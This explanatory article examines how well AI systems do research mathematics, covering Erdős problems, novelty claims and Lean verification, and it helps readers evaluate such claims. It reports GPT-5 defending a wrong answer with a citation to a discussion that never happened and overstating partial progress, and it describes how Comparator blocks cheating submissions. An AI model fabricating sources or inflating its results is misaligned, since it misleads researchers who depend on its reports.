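# How good AI systems are at research mathematics, and how selected demonstrations mislead about it

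## Research mathematics and the claims made for AI

Research mathematics is the search for facts that nobody has yet established, and for the ideas that explain them. Its main product is the theorem, which is a statement with a proof. A proof is an argument that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement with no step missing. For example, a short proof shows that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. If the number is prime, it is its own prime factor. If it is not, some smaller number above 1 divides it, and the same reasoning applies to that smaller number. The numbers cannot keep getting smaller while staying above 1, so the process ends at a prime that divides the original number.

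A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but cannot prove, and an open problem is a question with no known published solution. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, was an open problem until November 2026. A resolution is a proof or disproof that settles an open problem as the problem's author meant it. Many disproofs consist of a counterexample, a single object for which a general statement fails. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime, and Leonhard Euler later refuted him with n = 5, which gives 4,294,967,297, a number divisible by 641.

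Since the middle of 2025, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also resolved open problems. Resolving problems is only one part of research, so these results don't establish how good the models are at research as a whole.

### The stages of research

Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that a mathematician spends an ordinary day grinding through examples, guessing at lemmas (small auxiliary statements), trying to prove them to find out why they are wrong, adjusting the hypotheses, and looking for the right definitions. Much of this happens before there is anything to prove. A theorem can take one page or a hundred to prove depending on the definitions chosen, and whether anybody cares about the answer depends on which question the mathematician chose.

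Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, divides mathematical research into a loop of six stages. The first is discovery, in which someone notices a pattern and proposes a conjecture to explain it. The next two are problem solving and verification of the solution. The fourth is understanding, which means working out which idea in the proof is essential and how it connects to other results. The last two are communication, through papers, talks and teaching, and application to other problems, which starts the loop again. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford who builds AI systems for proving theorems, aims those systems only at problem solving and verification, and remarks that being a good problem solver is not the same as being a good mathematician.

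Competitions test an even narrower skill. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, work from a fixed syllabus, can train on decades of past papers, and know that every problem has a solution because the people who set it already know the answer. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats that month as the tipping point for the field.

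Researchers have none of these advantages. Liu points out that an open problem may have no solution within reach of known methods, and that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle some questions at all. A technique that solves one problem often fails on the next. Proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong lemma invalidates everything that depends on it. It is also hard to judge whether a partial step is useful until the whole argument is finished. The literature is an imperfect source for both people and models to learn from, because papers contain errors and present the finished proof without the failed attempts or intuition that led to it. An olympiad medal is therefore good evidence of skill at hard puzzles but rather weak evidence of research ability.

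### Formal proofs, benchmarks and harnesses

Mathematicians normally write proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A formal proof is one written in a language so precise that a computer can check it line by line. The most used of these languages is Lean, and the name also covers the program that does the checking. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives the main reason for choosing it as Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. The website of Lean has the theorem about prime factors as an example, and there the statement takes one line:

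`∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n`

In words, the formal statement is that for every n, if n is greater than 1, there is a k such that k is prime and k divides n. The lines below the statement contain the formal proof, which has the same two cases as the prose proof, one where n is prime and one where it has a smaller divisor.

A statement is separate from its proof, and Lean will accept a badly worded statement as readily as a good one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, contains a three-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will not accept a proof of this false version.

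A formal check also completes only one of Liu's six stages. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which attached a million-dollar prize to the problem in 2000, published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and predicted an arduous journey from there to "rigorous human understanding".

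A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed rule for marking the answers. One example is PutnamBench, which requires formal proofs for problems from a North American undergraduate competition. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score and the resolution of an open problem are different achievements that need different evidence, rather than lower and higher marks on one scale. A benchmark theorem only needs a proof that the computer accepts, but for a research claim someone must also ask whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, whether the result is new and how the system arrived at it.

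A harness is the program around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and checks its drafts. In Rethlas, a simple harness described in Liu's notes, one copy of a model writes a proof and a second copy, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, checks it. They repeat this until the second copy finds no errors or gaps. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas gave a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu presents this as one of a set of selected comparisons, so it shows that a harness can make the difference, but not how often it does. The result also means that a model's name does not fully identify the system that was tested.

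### The Erdős problems

Much of the evidence about AI and open problems concerns one collection, the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed them throughout his life in papers, letters and lectures, and offered money for the answers to some. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gathers them on a website. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 1,221 of them on 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved. A typical entry, such as Bloom's *Erdős Problem #143*, gives the partial results so far, records whether the statement has been formalized in Lean, and lets visitors mark the problem as difficult or tractable.

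The problems vary widely in depth. Erdős offered $5,000 for an answer to whether a set of whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length if the reciprocals of its members add up to infinity. Specialists have worked on this for decades, and even the case of runs of three numbers was a major result. By contrast, Liu describes Problem 728 as open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. In a passage quoted on the website *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Erdős himself says he cannot guarantee that even his favourites are all "acorns", meaning problems from which a larger theory might grow.

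It is also not always clear when an Erdős problem has been solved. In a February 2026 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Bloom said that for many of the problems this is "somewhat of a matter of taste", for instance when somebody has a proof that works only for large numbers. A bare count of Erdős problems solved by AI can therefore mean very little or a great deal.

### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

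The record since the olympiad is short, and most of it falls in 2026. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the easier Erdős problems. In February AI systems solved more than half of First Proof, a set of ten research questions chosen so that their answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, and in July Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems at once. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

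### A claim with eight blanks

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". Whether one agrees depends on which systems and problems are meant, how much the attempts cost, and how many failed, none of which the sentence specifies.

Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, writes the claim about AI as a template in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on his public lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. The template reads: at some time soon, some tools will, for some money and with some human supervision, manage some research tasks in some fields, at some success rate and to some standard of quality. Each way of filling in the "some" terms gives a different conjecture.

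One example is enough to support a weak version of the claim that AI can do research mathematics, and Quanta Magazine describes one. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the same university as Tao, took up a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's fast method for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody could prove that the method always settles at that point. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He checked each answer, kept what was correct and fed it back. After about twelve hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. The left-hand column of claims below describes what he did, and the right-hand column gives what an enthusiast might mean by the same claim.

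| Blank | A weak claim | A strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time | October 2025 | Today |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Any leading model on general sale |
| Cost | Several days of an expert's time | Under $100 a problem, and no expert time |
| Supervision | The expert checks every step | None once the problem is set |
| Tasks | One open problem, chosen by the expert | All six stages, from conjectures to explanations |
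| Fields | Optimisation theory | Every field |
| Success rate | At least once, after many wrong proofs | Most attempts |
| Quality | Correct after the expert's corrections | Fit to publish as it stands |

The weak claim is true, but the strong one goes far beyond the record of 2026, impressive as that record is. Most of what people want to know lies between the two. The blanks can also vary independently. A system might need no supervision but be very expensive, or be cheap and reliable in one field and useless in another. Liu notes that combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, relies on technique, parts of number theory and geometry on elaborate theory, and low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes in few dimensions, on pictures that are hard to put into words. It is unclear whether skill in one area carries over to another, for models or for people.

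Few announcements fill in all the blanks, and Tao complains that the missing entries are often the important ones, such as the number of attempts. He makes an exception for the second batch of First Proof. Its organisers gave ten problems with unpublished solutions to four AI systems, using models available to the public on 28 May 2026, and had experts referee the answers. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A passing grade meant that the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Somebody who pays for only one of the four systems may have a lower success rate.

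### Whether AI can do it, and how often

People easily confuse two kinds of claim about AI in research mathematics, only one of which includes a success rate. An existence claim is that AI has done a certain thing at least once. One verified success proves it, and no number of failures can refute it. A rate claim is that AI does the thing in a certain share of cases. It needs to come with the number of problems attempted and a description of them.

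OpenAI's release of October 2026 supports both an existence claim and a claim about rate. Its 372 results are far more than enough to show that a model can resolve open problems in many branches of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the results cover roughly 9 per cent of them. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which makes about 234 complete solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. Both claims are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first may well think the system solves most of the problems it tries.

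A system that rarely succeeds can still produce a result to announce if it tries enough problems. Suppose that it has the same chance p of solving each problem, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this is about 95 per cent. A system that solves half its problems would almost certainly have a success to announce too, so a reader who sees one success from each system cannot tell which is more reliable.

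Whether a single success or the success rate matters depends on the purpose. One correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough, even after a thousand failed attempts. But a mathematician deciding whether to spend a few hundred dollars on trying AI on her own problem needs to know the success rate for similar problems. If she works in topology, the rate on easy Erdős problems will not help her much.

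## Whether the problem was open and the solution new

Anyone who announces that AI has solved an open problem is claiming that nobody had published a solution before and that the model's proof contains something earlier papers do not. Both claims are hard to check. Finding an old solution settles the matter, but a poor search can miss one.

### What "open" means on a problem list

Bloom marks an Erdős problem as open when he knows of no paper that solves it. He says so under each open entry, and advises visitors to search the literature before spending much effort on the problem. He began the collection in 2023 because he found it hard to track which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries went from open to solved, and some of those solutions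 were already years old.

Such gaps are hard to avoid because the solutions are as scattered as the problems. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, spent some time on Problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found the solution in an old paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". He and Mark Sellke tell the story in their chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies from OpenAI and its collaborators. Sawhney and Sellke write that, in practice, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one.

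The site now takes each problem's status from a wiki that Tao set up to track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems and that others can update. In Huschenbeth's *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), a Lean community discussion thread, Bloom calls the status only a summary, and sometimes a somewhat arbitrary one. A few problems count as open even though only a finite computation remains. Problem 580 is one of them, probably because the computation is far too long for anyone to run.

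### The October 2025 announcement

In October 2025, Sawhney found Problem 339 while browsing Bloom's site. It concerns sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must then make up a non-vanishing fraction of all whole numbers. The question looked too approachable to still be open, so Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the solution. He contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his university to work at OpenAI, and together they searched for more such cases, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts.

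eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the order of the posts that followed. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Problem 339 by realizing that somebody else had solved it 20 years before. That was clear enough. Sellke then reported ten problems "listed as open" for which the model had found solutions, and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned this into "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that all of them had been open for decades.

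Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

Sawhney and Sellke published their own account in November. For every entry the site listed as open, they had given GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite that status. They found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more, and corrected a misprint in another entry. The references were generally accurate. They saw no case where the model falsely reported finding a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

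GPT-5 contributed a new idea to only one further problem, number 848. Erdős considered sets of numbers up to N in which, for any members a and b, the square of some prime divides ab + 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, in steps of 25, form one such set (7 × 32 + 1 is 225, a multiple of 25), and he asked whether any such set could be larger. People on Bloom's site had already made some progress. GPT-5 suggested that a single member outside the expected pattern severely restricts all the others. It made numerous errors trying to prove the result this way, but Sawhney and Sellke turned the idea into a complete proof that no set is larger. An accurate announcement would therefore have reported ten successful searches and one new solution, for which a model supplied the key step and people did the rest.

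The same mistake happened again on Christmas morning 2025, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of Problem 333 as the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem that people had not already solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

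### Why literature search is still useful

Bloom objected to the description, but he also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough", and the cases in Sawhney and Sellke's chapter support this. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has been cited by about 700 later works. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief aside between two theorems that was missed even in the published review of the paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier article in German. Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem and uses different vocabulary, so a search for the problem's wording would probably not have found it.

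For Problem 750, GPT-5 also had to supply a step. The problem asks for a graph, meaning a network of points and links, that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour. Any m of its points must also include nearly m/2 with no links among them. An older paper described graphs in which nearly all of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either. The larger group has nearly m/2 points, as Erdős wanted for the case in question. The deduction is easy, but an ordinary search engine would not have made it.

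Igor Pak, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, is quoted in Quanta Magazine as saying that ChatGPT can find connections that Google Scholar can't, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning. Failed searches also have some value. Bloom, Tao and others began to post them on the problem pages, and Sawhney and Sellke describe the result as a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution.

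Literature searches can also inflate counts of the problems AI has solved. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search. Such searches are useful to mathematicians, but they provide little evidence about whether the models can prove anything new.

### A scale of novelty

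A problem is contaminated when a solution, or most of one, is in the text a model was trained on or can look up. Following Tao, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) treats contamination as a matter of degree. The range runs from reproducing a solution in the training data towards applying or recombining known techniques, which can amount to legitimate research.

A model does not always cite the source when it retrieves a proof. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain type of error-correcting code needs, a question that had interested them for years. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer, at one point citing an online discussion that had never taken place. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that the number is at least n/2, rounded down, where n measures the size of the code. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed without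 its help that this many checks are enough. They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to his. A new query to GPT-5 Pro for information about the question returned Alon's paper.

Problem 1141 is an example of a known method applied directly. It concerns numbers n for which n − k² is prime whenever k² is less than n and k shares no factor with n. The number 60 qualifies because the only such k are 1 and 7, which give the primes 59 and 11. An internal OpenAI model proved that there are only finitely many such numbers. Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026), who published the proof, describe it as a short deduction from a theorem of Pollack. Nobody had published the answer, as far as they knew, but a specialist who had Pollack's theorem in mind might have found it quickly.

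The solution to Problem 1051, about whether certain infinite sums are irrational, is closer to a recombination of known results. An agent built on Google's Gemini found it during a sweep of the site's open entries, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The proof uses the classical idea of looking only at the tail of the sum and applying a known test for irrationality. Earlier papers had treated closely related problems without fully settling this one, and Feng and colleagues could see no earlier argument that the solution was obviously modelled on. They tentatively call it a slightly non-trivial result of mild wider interest. Mathematicians working with AI later extended it into a research paper.

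Of the Erdős problems solved with public models, Problem 1196 has the solution most likely to contain a new idea. It concerns primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, got the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, some prominent mathematicians had failed to solve the problem, and the model seems to have used a method entirely new for questions of this type. The result became part of a joint paper by Price, Barreto, Tao and others.

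In January 2026 Tao observed that the more of the work AI did on an Erdős problem, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. Fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Problem 1196 was an exception, so the pattern is no longer a reliable guide to how difficult or novel a new proof is.

### Why experts need time to judge

Feng and colleagues spent the most time and effort checking whether the correct solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended problems. At one stage they counted nine new autonomous solutions. After more searching and comments from outside experts, they reduced the count to five, and they describe even that classification as an upper bound on novelty. A Lean proof would not have removed the need for these checks, because it doesn't show whether someone else found the argument first.

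Feng and colleagues also read the agent's reasoning to check that it had not looked up the answers they classed as rediscoveries. This cannot rule out that the model absorbed an answer during training, perhaps through an intermediate source, and then reproduced it without credit, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The agent's counterexample for Problem 397 raises this concern because the problem is a variant of a question from the 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team, so the model's training data could have included the essential trick.

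Judging the method, unlike judging the result, requires knowing which steps specialists would regard as routine and which tricks they use without writing them down. Even specialists can describe the same proof very differently. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field, that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge said that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also commented on the proof, objected that it failed to credit closely related ideas in the literature, according to a reader's quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). These judgements are compatible, since an important new application can still owe a lot to earlier work.

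OpenAI had at least changed its procedure since October 2025 by publishing the outside mathematicians' remarks together with the proof. Bloom was one of those mathematicians, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

None of this is unique to AI. Most solutions to open problems combine existing ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed. People also repeat one another's work without knowing it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Still, Feng and colleagues consider it very unusual for mathematicians to announce a result that turns out to have been published already. They think this happens so often with AI and the Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them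 if people had found them. Some solutions may never have been published for the same reason.

### Why "open for fifty years" is weak evidence of difficulty

Announcements often give the age of a problem, but a problem that AI solves after 50 years has not necessarily resisted 50 years of effort. Many of the easier Erdős problems have never been studied seriously, according to a warning on Tao's wiki that The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises. The wiki also cautions that a problem may look open only because nobody has searched the literature properly.

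A 1981 paper answers Erdős Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, but its authors apparently did not realise that they had resolved one of Erdős's problems. The problem was considered open for years because nobody had connected the remark with the question.

Erdős and Graham posed Problem 281 in 1980, and in January 2026 Neel Somani obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. A user of Bloom's site then noticed that a little-known theorem of Rogers reduces the problem at once to a 1936 result by Harold Davenport and Erdős himself. But Tao described the model's proof as "rather different" from the earlier ones, so the method may well have been new even though the result followed easily from the literature. There was more novelty here than in finding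 the remark that answers Problem 1089.

A record of failed attempts is much better evidence of a problem's difficulty than its age. The entry for Problem 143, for example, lists a $500 prize, related theorems from 1935 and 1967, several weaker versions that Erdős asked about over the years, and a partial solution from 2025. Reports from specialists who got stuck on a problem are good evidence too. Prizes are a rougher guide, because they reflect only Erdős's view of a problem's importance or difficulty. When Bloom chose the hardest and most interesting open Erdős problems for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, he included many with no prize and left out some with large ones.

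By this standard, the AI solutions of problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183 were significant. All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers and partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast these problems with the many obscure ones that AI solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom estimates that, before August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre he chose for the benchmark.

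Problems with a long record are also safer for testing models, because someone who worked on them would probably have noticed a complete solution, but this only helps until somebody solves them. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, and suggests leaving such problems out when testing models trained after the solutions appeared. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers of First Proof's second batch, whose solutions were unpublished, also tried to exclude any question that a closely related published proof would answer. Unpublished work can still leak, as it did in the first batch, where one contributor had forgotten that a partial proof was on his own website, and a copy survived in a web archive.

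### How to check a claim

A reader without specialist training can do a good part of the checking:

1. Read the whole entry on the problem list, including the comments. Old solutions often come to light there first, and the entry shows whether anyone had made a serious attempt before.
2. Give the exact statement to a model with web access, and tell it to look for a solution even though the problem is supposed to be open. Ask as well for more general theorems that would imply the answer, and for the same question in the vocabulary of other fields. Then open the references and check that they really cover the problem.
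3. Start a fresh session and ask which published results come closest to the new proof. An announcement that discusses no earlier work at all deserves suspicion, since nearly every problem has some.
4. Compare the date of the first public solution with the end of the model's training data, and find out whether the model could search the web during the attempt. A solution published before either date could have reached it.
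5. Look for a named specialist outside the company who says what exactly is new: the answer, the method or only the combination. Praise for a proof's correctness doesn't settle this.
6. Give other people time to search. The old solution to Problem 333 came to light within hours, but an answer hidden in another field can take much longer to find. Until then, "first known solution" is a safer description than "first solution".

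## Whether the proof is correct and answers the question

Even if a model's proof is new, it may be wrong, or it may correctly answer a slightly different question from the one the problem's author asked. Mathematicians can gain confidence in a proof by having experts read it or by having a computer check a formal version, and the two methods catch different mistakes.

### What expert readers catch and miss

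An expert reader can judge whether each step holds, whether the proof answers the question, whether it credits earlier work and whether others could follow it. The referees of First Proof's second batch weighed all of these without knowing which system had written which answer. They could also call a flawed proof repairable, whereas a computer can only accept or reject it. But as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, the verdicts are subjective, and referees have to repeat the work for every new system.

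Experts also miss errors, especially in long proofs. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, a formal proof confirmed the result only in November 2026. The column also reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable, so the original readers missed faulty steps but were right about the theorem.

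Drafts by AI have the same problem. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted. One step needed a rule that sends different inputs to different outputs, and the draft's rule did not. The paper's authors noticed the gap only after Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, had produced a complete formal proof. This confused them until they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. A prose proof may therefore contain a mistake even when the formal proof published beside it guarantees the theorem.

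### How a formal check works

Somebody first has to write the problem in Lean, with a placeholder where the proof will go. Adamczewski and Bloom took the statements of 50 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains, and used an automatic translator for the other 18. Bloom then read each translated statement to check that it matched the original problem.

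The model then writes a Lean file that contains the same statement and a proof. It may use any method to do this, because the checker receives only the text of the file and does not rely on anything on the model's machine.

The check itself is the last step. Lean's *Comparator* is a program for judging proofs from people or models who might be trying to cheat. It compiles the original problem and the submission separately, each in a sandbox, which is a closed-off area where a program cannot tamper with the rest of the computer. It then rules out three kinds of cheating:

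- **Altered statements.** The theorem in the submission must be identical to the one in the original problem. A theorem that merely resembles it fails.
- **Redefined terms.** The same words can express an easier problem if a definition has changed. For example, many hard questions about primes would be trivial if "prime" meant "odd". Comparator therefore compares every definition that the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, with the trusted copy.
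- **Added axioms.** A proof must not assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean records every axiom that a proof uses, and Comparator rejects any that the organiser has not permitted. FrontierMath Erdős permits only Lean's three standard axioms. A step that the model left unfinished counts as an extra axiom, so it fails too.

Finally, Comparator replays the whole submission through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each inference against the rules of logic. Much of the rest of Lean consists of tools that help people and models find proofs. As Jiang and colleagues explain, these tools need not be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. An organiser can also have Comparator run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda, so that a false proof would have to exploit a fault in both to pass.

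For practical purposes, a proof that passes Comparator is correct. We still have to trust the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox, and the computer they run on, but these are the same for every problem. That is a great advantage over writing a separate checking program for each one. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark, used separate programs and had to drop two problems in July 2026 because their checkers might not have recognised correct solutions.

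Some proofs described as "verified in Lean" have passed a looser check than others. Lean allows a proof to settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. FrontierMath Erdős does not accept such proofs. *h1* (2026), a paper about an automated prover of that name, compares the prover with another system. Excluding proofs that relied on compiled code from this comparison removed 35 that had been accepted over nine runs, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

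The lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result. A correct argument may rely on standard theorems that nobody has added to Mathlib, and the model would have to prove those first. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than the argument itself, so scores on their benchmark may substantially understate mathematical ability.

### Whether the statement is the right one

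Comparator takes the original problem as given, so someone still has to establish that the formal statement is the one the problem's author intended (statement fidelity). Jiang and colleagues describe translation into Lean as a specification task, because a translation can compile and even have a proof while meaning something different from its source.

One missing condition is enough to make a hard problem easy. Consider this invented formal statement:

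`∀ N, ∃ p q, N < p ∧ p ≤ q ∧ q ≤ p + 2 ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q`

In words, beyond every number N there are primes p and q that are at most 2 apart. The formal version lets q equal p, so a model only has to prove that there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid did more than 2,000 years ago. Comparator would rightly accept that proof, since it proves the formal statement. Most readers, though, would assume that p and q are different, which would make the statement the twin prime conjecture, that pairs such as 11 and 13 never run out. Replacing `p ≤ q` with `p < q` would make the formal version match that conjecture.

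Erdős Problem 728 had a similar flaw before AI was involved. The problem is to find how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If b equals n, then a + b − n equals a, and both products are a! n!, so the first divides the second. Since a can be any number, the difference can be as large as one likes, and a formal proof of this would be correct but would have no mathematical value.

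*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that an extra condition removes such solutions by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0, so neither can reach n. Under this condition, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle proved that the difference can lie between any two chosen multiples of log n, for infinitely many n. Someone else might have repaired the wording differently, but the solution satisfies any condition that only keeps a and b well below n, because both are extremely close to n/2. The proof does not show how large the difference can get, and Tao observed that the same argument works for differences much larger than log n.

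Problem 741 is harder to interpret because "density" has several standard meanings. The problem is whether every set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can be split into two parts so that the pairwise sums within each part also have positive density. The density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to it. But this share may not approach a limit. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, it keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9. This set has no exact density, but it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

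An AI agent disproved the claim in Problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remains open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, but Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved. A Lean proof at least makes clear which version it is about, because the formal statement has to use one definition of density.

The same agent resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems, including Problem 741. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven problems unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and, for Problem 138, only a variant that Erdős had also posed, and both problems remain open. Counting statements therefore gives nine successes, while counting problems gives four, or five if Problem 741 is included.

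A result about a variant can still settle the original. In Problem 26, one of the four, the agent disproved a weaker version of the claim, which disproves the original too because the original implies the weaker version. A proof of a stronger version also proves the original. But a proof of a weaker version or a disproof of a stronger one leaves the original open, and readers can easily miss this difference if they see only a headline.

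Sometimes the translation into Lean is wrong. The h1 prover resolved eight targets from Formal Conjectures, but two of them, from a list of graph theory conjectures called Written on the Wall II, were resolved only after their statements had been corrected. Such mistakes can make a task too easy, too hard or impossible, so they don't always favour the model.

When a problem requires a value and the organiser leaves a blank for it, a solver can fill the blank by restating the question, and Comparator can't detect that this answer is useless. Lean's documentation therefore recommends an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a problem contains such a blank. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew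 in August 2026 that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

A few simple tests catch many faulty statements. A reader can try zero and other small values, set two variables equal, and look up each term to check which definition is meant. Trying zero exposes the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the opening section. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is another warning sign. These tests don't replace someone who knows the problem's history, but they take minutes and don't require understanding the proof.

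### The checking of OpenAI's October release

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, with a Lean proof for each, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The much larger release of 6 October was less thoroughly checked. Its announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, promised formal proofs for many of the results and more as the company obtained them.

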